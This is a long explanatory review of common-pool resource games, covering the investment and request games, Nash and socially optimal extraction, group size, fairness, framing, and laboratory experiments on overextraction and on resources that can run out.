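# Common-pool resource games: overextraction, framing and what they suggest about AI

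## The game and what theory predicts

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. The usual examples are fishing grounds, pastures, groundwater basins and irrigation canals, and Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) adds parking garages and mainframe computers. EconPort's *Classification Table for Types of Goods*, a page of an online economics handbook, sorts all goods by these two properties. A hamburger is a private good because its owner can keep other people away from it and it is gone once somebody eats it. Street lighting is a public good because nobody can keep users away and one person's use leaves as much light as before for everyone else. A fishery is like street lighting in that it is hard to keep people out, but like a hamburger in that a fish one person catches is gone for everyone else.

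The tragedy of the commons is the prediction that people with free access to a common-pool resource will take more than is good for them as a group. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the open sea yields no rent, which is what a group earns from a resource beyond what the same effort would earn elsewhere. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, named the problem and illustrated it with an open pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, nearly +1, and bears only a fraction of the −1 loss that the extra grazing causes the herders together, so every herder keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" and recommended coercion that a majority of the people affected agree to. Karpoff (2021) calls this account conceptually flawed and prefers the earlier property-rights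 literature, including Gordon's article. Ostrom, a political scientist, agreed that the logic holds under its assumptions, but objected that herders and fishers, unlike the prisoners in the textbook dilemma, can often change their situation, and that some have governed their own resources for long periods.

Researchers use common-pool resource games to establish how much the payoffs alone would lead people to take, so that they can tell whether talk, rules or wording change that amount.

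### The investment game

In an investment game the return per unit extracted falls smoothly as the group takes more. Each player starts with e tokens and decides how many of them, x, to put into extracting the resource. The rest earn a fixed return w elsewhere. EconPort's *Investment Game* gives the general form, with X for the group's total extraction:

payoff = w(e − x) + (x/X)(aX − bX²)

The last bracket is the group's total harvest, which rises and then falls as X grows. Each player gets a share of it in proportion to x. X cancels, so every unit extracted earns a − bX, and each unit that anyone takes lowers the return on all the others.

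One set of numbers will do for everything below. There are 4 players with 60 tokens each. A token outside the resource earns 40 points, a unit of extraction earns 240 − X, and y = 60 − x is what the player leaves outside:

payoff = 40y + (240 − X)x

Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2018) used these payoffs with students in Oslo in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*. Substituting for y gives 2,400 + (200 − X)x. A player who stays out of the resource gets 2,400, and (200 − X)x is the player's share of the rent.

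Take the selfish calculation first. Suppose the other three players take T units between them. The player then wants to make (200 − T − x)x as large as possible. This expression is zero at x = 0 and again at x = 200 − T, and it peaks halfway between, so the best choice is

x = (200 − T)/2

If all four players choose this way and end up at the same x, then T = 3x, and solving gives x = 40. This is the Nash level, named after the mathematician John Nash, at which no player can earn more by changing only their own choice. Total extraction is 160, and each player earns 2,400 + 40 × 40 = 4,000.

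The group's rent is (200 − X)X, which is zero at X = 0 and X = 200 and peaks at X = 100. The social optimum, the extraction that gives the group the highest total payoff, is therefore 25 for each of the four players, and each earns 2,400 + 100 × 25 = 4,900. Extracting more than 25 each (overextraction) or less (under-extraction) lowers the group's payoff.

Each player can earn more by taking more than 25 if the others stay at 25. The fourth player would then earn the most by taking 62.5, but has only 60 tokens and so takes 60. Total extraction rises to 135, and the fourth player earns 2,400 + 65 × 60 = 6,300, while the other three fall to 4,025 each. Compared with everyone taking 25, the fourth player gains 1,400 and the other three together lose 2,625.

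| What the players take | Total | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25 each | 100 | 4,900 each |
| 40 each | 160 | 4,000 each |
| 25, 25, 25 and 60 | 135 | 4,025 for the three, 6,300 for the fourth |
| 50 each | 200 | 2,400 each |
| 60 each | 240 | 0 each |

In the third row, the three players whom the fourth exploits still earn 25 points more than they would if everyone played the Nash level. But they see the fourth player earn 6,300, and they know that any one of them could raise their own payoff to 4,425 by taking 45.

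The incentives also differ greatly between the social optimum and the Nash level. At the social optimum, a player who takes 26 instead of 25 gains 74 points but reduces each of the others' earnings by 25, so the group loses one point. Hardin's herder faces the same kind of incentive. At the Nash level, a player who cuts back from 40 to 39 loses 1 point and gives the others 120 in total. A player therefore gives up very little by taking the first steps away from the Nash level, but much more by taking the last steps towards the optimum. If real groups still fail to take the first steps, the money each player would lose is a poor explanation.

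Hardin's herders add animals "without limit", but the players in this game stop at 40 units each because they bear part of the damage themselves. Each further unit lowers the return by one point, so a player with 40 units in the resource loses 40 points on them. Gordon's fishery with no rent corresponds to 50 units each. X is then 200, and a unit of extraction earns 240 − 200 = 40, the same as a token outside. Everybody has 2,400 points, as if the resource did not exist. Open entry leads there because newcomers keep arriving for as long as the resource earns them more than the alternative. A closed group can get there too if its members look at the average return and ignore how their own extra units lower it. This is a plausible mistake, since EconPort reports that the most basic rule players described in questionnaires was to extract more when the resource earned more per token than the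 alternative, and less when it earned less. Four players who all followed that rule would settle only at a total of 200. Beyond that total, extraction earns less than the alternative, and at 60 units each every player ends with nothing instead of the 2,400 points available without extracting.

### How group size enters

The same steps work for any number of players N. With everyone at the same x, the best choice satisfies x = (200 − (N − 1)x)/2, which gives x = 200/(N + 1). Total extraction is 200N/(N + 1), which leaves each unit earning 200/(N + 1) more than it would outside. Multiplying the two gives the rent at the Nash level:

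200²N/(N + 1)²

The largest possible rent is 100 × 100, or 200²/4. Dividing the first by the second, the 200s cancel, and the share of the maximum rent that the group earns at the Nash level is

4N/(N + 1)²

At the Nash level, 4 players earn 16/25, or 64%, of the maximum rent, and 8 players earn 32/81, or about 40%. The best-known laboratory version has 8 players, w = 5, a = 23 and b = 0.25, which puts the group optimum at 36 tokens and the Nash level at 64, or 8 per player. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the Nash outcome of that game as 39 percent of the joint optimum, which matches the formula. The percentage depends on whether an article measures rent or total payoff. In the 4-player example, the Nash level yields 64% of the maximum rent but 82% of the maximum total payoff, because total payoff includes the 2,400 points that players could have had anyway.

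| Players | Nash level, each | Nash level, total | Share of maximum rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 89% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 64% |
| 8 | 22.2 | 177.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 190.5 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 198.0 | 4% |

(The first two rows assume that players have enough tokens; with only 60 each they could not take that much.)

As the group grows, each member takes less but the group takes more in total. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, derive the same pattern for the 8-player game and add that the Nash level does not depend on the number of tokens players start with, so a selfish player should take 8 whether they start with 10 or 25.

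The results in the last column depend on how many people decide independently, not on how crowded the pasture is. The size of the resource cancelled out of the formula, so doubling the pasture along with the number of herders doesn't help, and eight herders on a double pasture still lose 60% of the rent. If four players form two pairs and each pair decides as one, the group keeps 89% of the rent instead of 64%. A single owner loses nothing, which is the theoretical case for privatising a resource or putting one authority in charge of it. The formula doesn't cover whether an owner or authority knows the right number of cows, or what it costs to enforce that number, and Ostrom stressed both issues.

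### The request game

The other common design is simpler, and the difficulty in it is of another kind. In a request game everyone gets what they ask for unless the total exceeds the pool, and then nobody gets anything. Writing r for a player's request, R for the sum of all requests and S for the size of the pool:

payoff = r if R ≤ S, and 0 if R > S

Suppose four players share a pool of 100 units and each asks for 25. A player who asks for 26 instead brings the total to 101, which leaves everyone with nothing, and a player who asks for 24 gets only 24. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. It is also efficient, because the players use the whole pool. In the investment game, by contrast, players have a reason to depart from the efficient outcome.

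But requests of 40, 30, 20 and 10 have the same property, and so do requests of 97, 1, 1 and 1. Any set of requests that adds up to exactly 100 is an efficient equilibrium. The request game is therefore a coordination problem, because the players agree that they should not exceed the pool but disagree about who should get what, and they have to settle it without talking. The game also has bad equilibria. If everyone asks for 34, any three requests already exceed the pool, so no player can bring the total down to 100 alone, and none has a reason to try.

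Overextraction in a request game can therefore come from wrong guesses without greed, or from a sensible gamble. Suppose a player thinks the other three are equally likely to ask for a total of 50 or 80. Asking for 20 is safe and yields 20. Asking for 50 yields either 50 or nothing, which averages 25. A player who cares only about the average takes the gamble and destroys the pool half the time. The equal split has an advantage here because it is the one division that every player can work out and expect the others to work out too.

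### How a public goods game differs

Much of what people believe about cooperation in the laboratory comes from a third design, the public goods game. Players pay into a pot and share its proceeds equally, regardless of who paid. The game differs from the commons in two ways that bear on whether wording can make people cooperate, although researchers have often treated the two as the same problem, with giving in place of taking.

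In a linear public goods game with numbers close to the ones above, each of four players has 60 tokens. A token kept earns its owner 40 points, and a token put in the pot earns each of the four players 20 points, or 80 in all. A player therefore loses 20 points net for each token contributed, however much the others contribute. A selfish player keeps all 60 tokens. If everyone does this, each player earns 2,400 points, but each would earn 4,800 if everyone contributed all their tokens.

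In the investment game, a selfish player's best choice depends on how much the others take. The rule x = (200 − T)/2 means that for every 2 units the others leave in the resource, a selfish player wants to take 1 more. If the others take 60 each, the best reply is only 10, because there is little left to earn. If they take 40 each, it is 40, and if they take 25 each, it is everything the player has. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes because restraint by others raises a player's own gain from taking more. Unlike the linear public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, the investment game therefore has no selfish strategy that is best whatever the others do. The effect is stronger in the request game, where a selfish player can safely claim every unit the others give up.

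The second difference is rivalry. A player who puts a token into the pot gives 20 points to each of the others, whether or not they contribute. In the investment game, a player who leaves one more unit in the resource adds 1 point to the return on every unit taken, so the players who take the most benefit the most. A player taking 25 units gains 25 points, and a player taking 60 gains 60. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, regard this as the fundamental difference between the two games. They designed a common-pool game and a public goods game, both with quadratic payoffs, to have the same social optimum, but the Nash equilibria still differed. Groups in both games started fairly close to the efficient level and then moved quickly towards the equilibrium of the game they were in.

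A game can have one of these differences without the other. If the proceeds of the pot rise ever more slowly as contributions grow, the others' contributions weaken a player's own reason to give, even though everyone still shares equally. Isaksen and colleagues used a game of this sort to separate strategic substitutes from rivalry. Generous behaviour in a linear public goods game, where nobody can profit from it more than anybody else, is weak evidence about how people would behave in a fishery.

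### Players who care about fairness

Many people care about more than their own points, which the prediction so far ignores. Falk and colleagues worked out what happens to the prediction if some players dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a player values an outcome as the money earned, minus a penalty for earning less than the others or a usually smaller penalty for earning more.

Such players will hold at 25 units each only if they strongly dislike being ahead. At the optimum, an extra unit earns a player roughly 75 points and reduces each of the others' earnings by 25, which puts the player 100 points ahead of them. To leave the unit alone, the player must dislike being ahead by a point at least as much as losing three quarters of a point of income. That weight of three quarters is high, since in the model someone with a weight of one half is already indifferent between keeping a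 dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Four players with a weight of one half could sustain 33.3 units each, a bit less than halfway from the Nash level to the optimum.

That also assumes all four players are like this. A single selfish player rules out every equilibrium in which all players take the same amount below the Nash level. If a quarter of people are selfish, which Falk and colleagues consider an optimistic guess, a random group of 8 has no selfish member about 10% of the time, and a random group of 4 about 32% of the time. Equilibria in which only some players hold back are possible, but they need more than half the group to be non-selfish and to mind being ahead quite strongly relative to how much they mind being behind. Falk and colleagues expect this combination to be rare.

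Dislike of inequality can also increase extraction. When the others take too much, a player can reduce their lead by also taking more, because this then hurts the others more than it hurts the player. The model therefore allows equilibria above the Nash level, where a selfish group would never settle. Fair-minded players don't necessarily help a commons, because they tend to match what others take. Material incentives push them the opposite way, towards taking less when others take more and more when others take less.

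### When the stock carries over

In the games above, the resource is fully restored each round, unlike a real fishery. Ostrom distinguishes the stock (the fish in the water) from the flow (the fish people take out), and notes that a renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment. In a dynamic common-pool game, extraction in one round affects the stock in the next, so players have to weigh taking units now against leaving them for later.

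Suppose the stock that players leave in the lake grows by 20% before the next round. A sole owner who leaves one unit will then have 1.2 units. If the owner values a unit next round at d times a unit now, leaving it is worthwhile when 1.2 × d is greater than 1, that is, when d exceeds about 0.83. A less patient sole owner would empty the lake at once. The social optimum in a dynamic game therefore depends on patience, and a collapsed stock alone does not show that the players failed to cooperate.

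With four users, each has much less reason to leave fish. If they will split next round's fish equally, a user who leaves one unit gets back only 0.3 of a unit. However patient the user is, leaving the unit is worthwhile only if it more than quadruples. Sharing therefore makes patient people behave as though they were impatient. Gordon described this situation when he wrote of fish left in the sea that "there is no assurance that they will be there for him tomorrow". Faster regrowth reduces the problem, and the experiments that vary it directly test this reasoning.

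Patience can also support restraint through the threat of punishment, even when the resource resets. If the four players of the worked example meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can threaten to go to the Nash level for good once anybody takes more than 25. Cheating then gains 1,400 points once and loses 900 in every later round, so even selfish players could keep to 25 if d is at least 1,400/2,300, or about 0.61. The threat fails when the last round is known. No punishment can follow that round, so everyone plays the Nash level there, which removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the start. Most laboratory games have a fixed number of rounds, so the prediction for selfish players remains 40 in each round. The threat also requires that players can see when somebody has cheated and believe that the others will carry it out.

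### A scale for cooperation, and three kinds of frame

Comparing games with different numbers requires a common scale. Isaksen and colleagues use one called the degree of cooperation, on which 0 is the Nash level and 1 the social optimum:

degree of cooperation = (Nash level − extraction) / (Nash level − social optimum)

In the worked example this is (40 − x)/15. A group that takes 32.5 each scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 each scores −0.67. A negative score means the group took more than the Nash level. The scale measures units taken, and earnings do not change linearly with it. The group at 0.5 earns 4,675 each, which is three quarters of the way from 4,000 to 4,900. A higher score is not always better, because a group that takes only 10 each scores 2 but earns 4,000 each, the same as at the Nash level.

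A frame is a way of describing a game without changing its choices or payoffs. Experimenters have used three kinds. A label frame changes the name or setting, such as calling the same game the "Community Game" in one session and the "Wall Street Game" in another. An externality frame stresses either the good that restraint does to others or the harm that taking does. In the worked example, the group has 240 tokens, so 240 − X is the total left outside the resource. Experimenters can therefore tell players that each unit they extract earns 240 minus everything the group extracts, or that it earns the sum of everything the group leaves alone, without changing the game. In a give or take frame, the resource either starts in private hands and players give, or starts in the pool and players take. Even a plain version needs some wording, and "invest" and "request" have different connotations.

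Framing should not affect players who are selfish and calculate correctly. Isaksen and colleagues describe two ways it might affect everyone else. People may feel differently about helping and harming, in which case an externality frame should shift behaviour in any game. A frame may also change what people expect of one another, and therefore how they act, but this requires a game with more than one equilibrium. A linear public goods game has several once players care enough about matching each other. The investment game can also have several, but strategic substitutes make this less likely, because a player who expects more restraint from the others gains more by taking. The request game has a great many, even among selfish players. On this reasoning, a well-chosen frame can help most where players only need to agree on a division, and much less where each player would still earn more by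 breaking the agreement.

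## Experiments with a resource that resets each round

To tell whether a label changes what a group takes, one has to know what groups take when the instructions are plain. The standard measurement comes from Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, who turned Gordon's fishery into the 8-player investment game. Students received either 10 or 25 tokens in every round and could not talk to one another. The instructions spoke of two markets, the first being the fixed alternative and the second the common-pool resource. With the numbers given earlier for this game, the payoff formula is:

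payoff = 5(e − x) + (23 − X/4)x

This wording contains no reference to fish or pastures, but it is not quite neutral, since people who hear "market" may think of themselves as investors.

The social optimum is 36 tokens in total. The Nash level is 64, or 8 each, which leaves the group about 40% of the maximum rent. In a working paper, Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) set out to test Gordon's more pessimistic prediction that users consider only the average return and so would take 72 tokens, the total at which no rent is left.

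*Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) recalculates the results in blocks of five rounds, using session records that Ostrom, Gardner and Walker published in 1994. The records cover 20 rounds and three groups in each condition.

| Rounds | 10 tokens: total taken | 10 tokens: share of maximum rent | 25 tokens: total taken | 25 tokens: share of maximum rent |
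|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.6 | 52% | 75.5 | −22% |
| 6–10 | 64.7 | 36% | 72.4 | −3% |
| 11–15 | 64.7 | 36% | 68.5 | 17% |
| 16–20 | 64.6 | 36% | 65.2 | 34% |
| Nash level | 64 | 40% | 64 | 40% |

A negative share means the group earned less than if nobody had used the resource. The 10-token groups started slightly below the Nash level and reached it by the second block. The 25-token groups started by extracting past the point where the rent is gone, and took most of the session to cut back. Their degree-of-cooperation score rose from −0.41 in the first five rounds to −0.04 in the last five.

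The published averages differ somewhat from those in the table, though the 25-token groups do worse in both. Ostrom gives 34% of the maximum rent for the 10-token groups and 21% for the 25-token groups, while the blocks in the table average 40% and 7%. Buckley and colleagues note that their figures do not match the originals but give no reason.

Each condition had only three groups, but ten other groups did no better in the ten rounds they played before the experimenters let them talk. Four groups with 10 tokens earned 33% of the maximum rent in the first five rounds and 28% in the next five. Six groups with 25 tokens earned 10% and then −12%. Buckley and colleagues also report their own version with 12 players, 28 tokens each and different payoffs. The formula 4N/(N + 1)², which depends only on the number of players, puts the Nash rent for 12 players at 28% of the maximum. Their four groups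 came close to this, earning 38%, 29% and 27% in successive blocks.

### Why more tokens made groups worse

If players were selfish and calculated correctly, the extra 15 tokens would have stayed in the first market. They did not, partly because a larger endowment leaves more room for mistakes, nearly all of it in the harmful direction. A player with 10 tokens can exceed the Nash level by at most 2, while a player with 25 can exceed it by up to 17.

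A group whose members choose at random provides a simple benchmark. With 10 tokens each, the average choice is 5 and the total is about 40, close to the social optimum of 36, and the group would earn 93% of the maximum rent on average. With 25 tokens each, the average choice is 12.5 and the total is about 100, and the group would lose two and a half times the maximum rent on average. Confusion therefore cannot explain why the 10-token groups took too much, because confused players would have taken less than they did. It could explain much of what the 25-token groups did in the early rounds. Their later improvement looks like people learning to stop losing money, and can be explained without assuming that they became more public-spirited.

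Extra tokens also let one person do more damage. Suppose seven of the eight players invest the optimal 4.5 tokens each and the eighth invests everything. If each player has 10 tokens, this reduces the group's rent by about 2%. If each has 25, it reduces the rent by about a third, and a second player doing the same eliminates the rest. Ostrom, Gardner and Walker called the 25-token game more fragile for this reason, and compared the difference to that between small boats and trawlers.

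The comparison is flawed because a point was worth one cent in the 10-token sessions and half a cent in the 25-token sessions, so careless play also cost less in the 25-token sessions. The pay difference probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since the same researchers saw no systematic effect of higher or lower pay in an initial set of 18 sessions.

### Groups near the Nash level, individuals away from it

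In the late rounds, the group's average came close to game theory's prediction, the Nash strategy of 8 tokens, but Ostrom reports that in many sessions no player used that strategy.

That can happen because a token's return depends only on the total. If four players take 10 and four take 6, the total is still 64 and the return is the same as if everyone took 8. Each of them would gain only a quarter of a point by moving one token towards 8, because a player who is d tokens away from the best choice loses d²/4 points. Players therefore have little incentive to move towards 8 once the total is right. The incentives are much stronger when the total is wrong, and they apply to every player at once. If all eight players take 6, for instance, any one of them can gain 14 points by going up to 10.

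The totals did not settle either. EconPort describes a pulsing pattern in a 25-token version of the game, where players crowded into the resource until it paid less than the alternative, pulled out, and came back when the return recovered. Other players did the reverse, cutting back when the return was high because they expected everyone else to rush in. A mixture of the two types can hold the total roughly steady without anybody working out an equilibrium.

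To test how much the calculation matters, Apesteguia (2006) gave some groups the payoff function and withheld it from others. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018), a survey of experiments on uncertainty, reports that average extraction was the same with and without the function. People evidently don't need to solve for the Nash level to end up near it.

After every round, the players in Apesteguia's experiment learned the group's total investment and the total, average and marginal payoffs from the resource. The marginal payoff tells players whether investing one more token would have raised their earnings, which is all a selfish person needs to know to earn more by trial and error. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that players work out the equilibrium in advance, but leaves open whether they are selfish. If people base their choices on what they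 earned in the last round, a label is most likely to affect them in the first few rounds, before they have learned from experience which choices earn more.

### Counting 123 experiments

Most later experiments changed one feature of this game or of the request game. The broadest survey of them, a narrative review, covers 123 common-pool experiments published or posted between 1980 and 2021. The reviewers searched three academic databases and drew on the Cooperation Databank, a collection of experiments on cooperation. They kept experiments that varied either the resource or the rules for using it, and left out purely observational field studies and studies that only compared different kinds of people. Changes in wording alone fall outside both categories. For each feature, the reviewers counted how many experiments found more extraction, less extraction or no effect.

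| Feature of the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger group | No effect in 5 of 7 experiments, worse management in 2 |
| Uncertain size of the pool | More extraction in 16 of 16 |
| Uncertain number of players | Less extraction in 2 of 2 |
| Players move in sequence | Early movers take more in 9 of 9 |

It is easy to read too much into these counts, because they weight small experiments the same as large ones and trivial effects the same as huge ones. They are especially misleading when most experiments report no effect. Suppose larger groups do manage a resource worse, but each experiment is so small that it has only a 30% chance of detecting this. About two of seven experiments would then find the effect and five would miss it, which matches the counts in the table.

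A unanimous count has weaknesses too. Researchers are less likely to write up null results, and although the reviewers accepted unpublished papers, they could only find those that somebody had posted. The 16 experiments on uncertain pools are also not fully independent, because Amnon Rapoport or David Budescu, who developed the design with Ramzi Suleiman, is an author of nine of them. Counting each experiment as one vote also hides some mixed results. In a 2001 experiment by Rapoport and Au, one of the 16, uncertainty increased requests when the largest request carried a penalty but not when the smallest earned a bonus, according to Mantilla. The reviewers describe their counts as groundwork for a meta-analysis of individual data, which could measure the size of each effect.

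The designs of the experiments on group size matter more than how many found an effect. In the investment game, going from 4 to 8 players should raise total extraction by only 11% but cut the group's rent by more than a third. Experimenters who measure extraction are therefore looking for a much smaller difference than those who measure earnings. Several of the experiments that found no effect also gave players some other help or a different task. Pavitt and Broomell let groups of three to eight talk between rounds, and Janssen and colleagues had players pay into a shared facility before drawing on it. In a one-shot request game without such help, Budescu and colleagues found that larger groups asked for more in total and exceeded the pool more often. Nearly all the groups had fewer than ten members, so these results are weak evidence about a resource with hundreds of users.

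In 1986 Brewer and Kramer found that group size did not affect how much people took from a shared pool. But when the experimenters described an equivalent choice as contributing to a public good, people in larger groups kept more for themselves than people in smaller groups.

### Moving first

In the sequential version of the request game, players make their requests one after another. A selfish first mover should claim almost the whole pool and leave each of the others a token amount, since later players would rather have a little than nothing. In experiments, first movers ask for less than that, but requests still fall steadily from the first player to the last.

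In one version of the game, players know their place in the line but not what anyone before them has requested. Mantilla points out that this should be no different from everyone choosing at once, because a player who goes third without knowing the first two requests has the same information as a player in a simultaneous game. Yet players at the front still requested more and players at the back less. When the experimenters asked, players said they expected others to request more from early positions.

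The order of moves works here much like a frame. It gives the group a shared idea of who should get more, without changing the choices, the payoffs or what anyone knows about the others' requests. In a request game with many possible divisions, that shared idea can determine which division the group reaches. The reviewers report that order strongly affected how requests were distributed but hardly affected their sum.

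People also care how positions are assigned. In a 1996 experiment, Suleiman, Rapoport and Budescu kept players in the same position for several rounds. Players at the front took the usual advantage when places had been won in an auction or a general knowledge quiz, but most of that advantage disappeared when places were random. Players at the end can always ruin the round for everybody by asking for too much, and they may be more willing to do so when they think the first player has no right to a larger share.

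### Not knowing how much there is

Experimenters usually make the pool's size uncertain by giving players a range and telling them that every size within it is equally likely. Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman did this in 1990 with groups of five. The pool was exactly 500 units in one condition, between 250 and 750 in another, and between 0 and 1,000 in a third, so the average was always 500. If the players' requests added up to more than the pool turned out to hold, nobody got anything.

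A wider range of possible pool sizes gives selfish players a reason to ask for more. If the range is 250 to 750 and each of the five players asks for 125, the pool is large enough for the total of 625 a quarter of the time. A player who asks for one more unit therefore gains 0.25 on average from that unit. But the request also lowers the chance of success by 1/500, which reduces the player's average payoff by 125/500, or 0.25. The two effects cancel, so no player gains by changing their request. The extra unit would also lower the average payoff of each of the other four players by 0.25, but a selfish player has no reason to count that. The group would earn the most if the requests added up to only 375.

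| Size of the pool | Total request, selfish players | Chance that the pool is large enough | Total request, best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 375 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 500 |

Players who know the size of the pool only have to agree on how to divide it. If the size is very uncertain, they face the same conflict as in the investment game, because each player bears only part of the risk that their own request creates. A label that helps people settle on equal shares should have less effect in that case.

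Mantilla reports that total requests rose as the range widened, as did players' estimates of the pool and of what the others would request. In a follow-up with ranges from 10 to 560 units, selfish players should have lowered their requests slightly across the narrow ranges and raised them only across the wide ones. People adjusted their requests less than that, and only 31 of 60 showed the predicted dip and rise.

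Players in the 1990 experiment also weren't simply maximising their own money. Budescu and colleagues paid some players more per unit than others, and those paid twice as much per unit requested about 70% as many units. Splitting the earnings equally would have required 50%, and splitting the units equally 100%, so their requests fell between these two ideas of fairness.

### Not knowing how many are taking

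Two experiments found that people request less when they don't know how many players are in their group. In 2003, Au and Ngai told some participants that their group was equally likely to have any number of members from three to seven, and compared them with participants who knew that their group had five. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues did the same in 2008 with a range of two to eight.

Players who didn't know the size of their group asked for less than a fifth of the pool, the equal share among five, although selfish players who worked out their best request would have asked for more. Suppose the group could have anywhere from three to seven members. A careful group would ask for a seventh each, which is safe at any of those sizes. But if everyone else asks for a seventh, a selfish player earns more on average by asking for three sevenths, which still fits within the pool if the group has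 five members or fewer. A selfish player would also gain by asking for more if the common request were a sixth or a fifth. Only when everyone asks for a quarter does asking for more stop raising a player's average earnings.

Psychologists have offered three explanations for the effect of an uncertain pool, which the experiments on group size help to test. The first is wishful thinking, in which people believe the pool is as large as they would like it to be. Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling, who favoured this explanation, compared people who only guessed the size of the pool, people whose request the rest of the group automatically copied, and people in the ordinary game. If requests rise with uncertainty even when everyone else copies them, greed at the others' expense cannot be the reason. Their follow-up experiments also pointed to wishful thinking, though Mantilla notes that departures from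 an equal-sharing norm could explain the results of one of them. Wishful thinking should also lead people to hope for a small group and ask for more, but in the experiments on group size they asked for less.

A second possibility is that people overestimate whatever they are unsure of. They would then imagine a larger pool and take more, or imagine a larger group and take less. This fits both results, but it comes close to restating them, because nobody has explained why people would always overestimate.

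The third explanation is that uncertainty weakens the rule of equal shares. When everyone knows that five people are dividing 500 units, 100 is the obvious request. When people can't work out an equal share, they follow their own inclinations. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues measured those inclinations beforehand by asking people to divide money between themselves and a stranger. When the size of the pool was uncertain, competitive and individualistic people asked for more, and cooperative people did not change their requests. When the number of players was uncertain, cooperative people asked for less, and competitive and individualistic people did not change theirs. The two effects came from different people, which would explain why they point in opposite directions. Mantilla suggests that competitive and individualistic people did not ask for more when the number of players was uncertain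 because a large request is riskier if the group may be large. This explanation has the best support of the three, although most of that support comes from one team.

*Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025) tested a cruder kind of uncertainty. In its experiment, 83 pairs drew on a pool over several rounds, some knowing its size and others having only incomplete information about it. The pool refilled only if the pair took half of it or less. If they took more than half, the remainder carried over, and if they took everything, the game ended. Games ended sooner when players were unsure of the size. After the first round in which the pool failed to refill, everybody took less, and the uncertain pairs cut back the most, presumably because they had just learned something about the pool's size that the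 others already knew.

Friends did no better than strangers, although Spencer and colleagues recorded friendship on a three-point scale and advise caution about that result. The researchers also didn't pay players for the units they collected, so a player who made a reckless request lost only the chance to play the rest of the game.

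## Experiments with a resource that can run out

A group that takes too much from a pool that resets loses one round's earnings, but if the stock carries over, it can lose the earnings from every later round too. Even selfish players may therefore have a reason to hold back when the stock carries over. How strong that reason is depends on how fast the stock regrows and how many rounds are left, and players can misjudge regrowth badly.

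### How experimenters build a lake

Experimenters have to choose a starting stock, a limit on what each player can take, a rule for regrowth and a rule for when play ends. Chapman (2017), in *Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment*, describes a version with 64 students in groups of four who could not talk. The stock starts at 32 units, each player can take up to 10 units a round, and the game lasts 20 rounds or until nothing is left. Regrowth is logistic, which means that it is slow when few fish remain to breed, slow again when the lake is nearly full, and fastest in between. If S is the stock left after everyone has taken their share, the figures Chapman gives fit the formula

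regrowth = 2S(1 − S/32)

rounded to whole units. Regrowth peaks at 16 units, when 16 are left in the lake. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most a group can take round after round without shrinking the stock. Four players who take 4 each from a lake of 32 leave 16, which grow back to 32.

Suppose three of them take 4 and the fourth takes 5, so the group exceeds the sustainable yield by one unit each round.

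| Round | Stock | Taken | Left | Regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 31 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The lake loses only 4 units over the first three rounds, so a player watching the stock could easily think little is wrong. It loses 20 over the next three, because once the group leaves well under 16 units, each missing unit also reduces regrowth. The fourth player ends up with 32 units and the others with 26 each. If all four had taken 4 units until the last round and then split what was left, each would have had 84. Even in round 6, they could have restored the lake in a single round by taking one unit each, which would have left 16 units and brought the stock back to 32.

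Selfish players who calculate correctly would empty the lake in round 1. With four users, a unit is worth leaving only if it grows to more than 4 units, and in this lake it never grows to more than 3. Each player would therefore ask for the maximum of 10 units at once and get 8. The students earned far more, about 62 units each on average, or about 70% of the way from 8 to 84. Groups in the resetting investment game, by contrast, earned about what the Nash level predicts, or less. But the prediction for the lake game is so low that any group that holds back for a few rounds will beat it.

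Some groups kept the lake going to the end, while others emptied it early. Chapman found that the less successful groups exceeded the sustainable amount more often and by larger amounts. The size of the excess predicted group earnings better than its frequency did, but this is partly arithmetic, since large excesses empty the lake fastest.

### When selfish players could keep the resource

*Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992) added a risk of collapse to the investment game. The more a group extracted in a round, the more likely it was to destroy the resource and end the game. In one version, any extraction carried some risk, and selfish players would run a large risk of destruction. Every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly.

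In another version, the group could extract up to a known limit without any risk. Staying within this safe zone earned close to the maximum rent. It was also an equilibrium, because a player who expected the others to stay within the limit would lose more by endangering later rounds than they could gain by taking extra now. Some groups moved towards the safe equilibrium but generally could not hold it, and most groups destroyed the resource in this version too. The game could have lasted 20 rounds, but *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2012) gives the median duration as six. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction* (Muller and Vickers, 1996) repeated the experiment and again found rapid destruction, except that three of five groups stayed in the safe zone when they could talk face to face.

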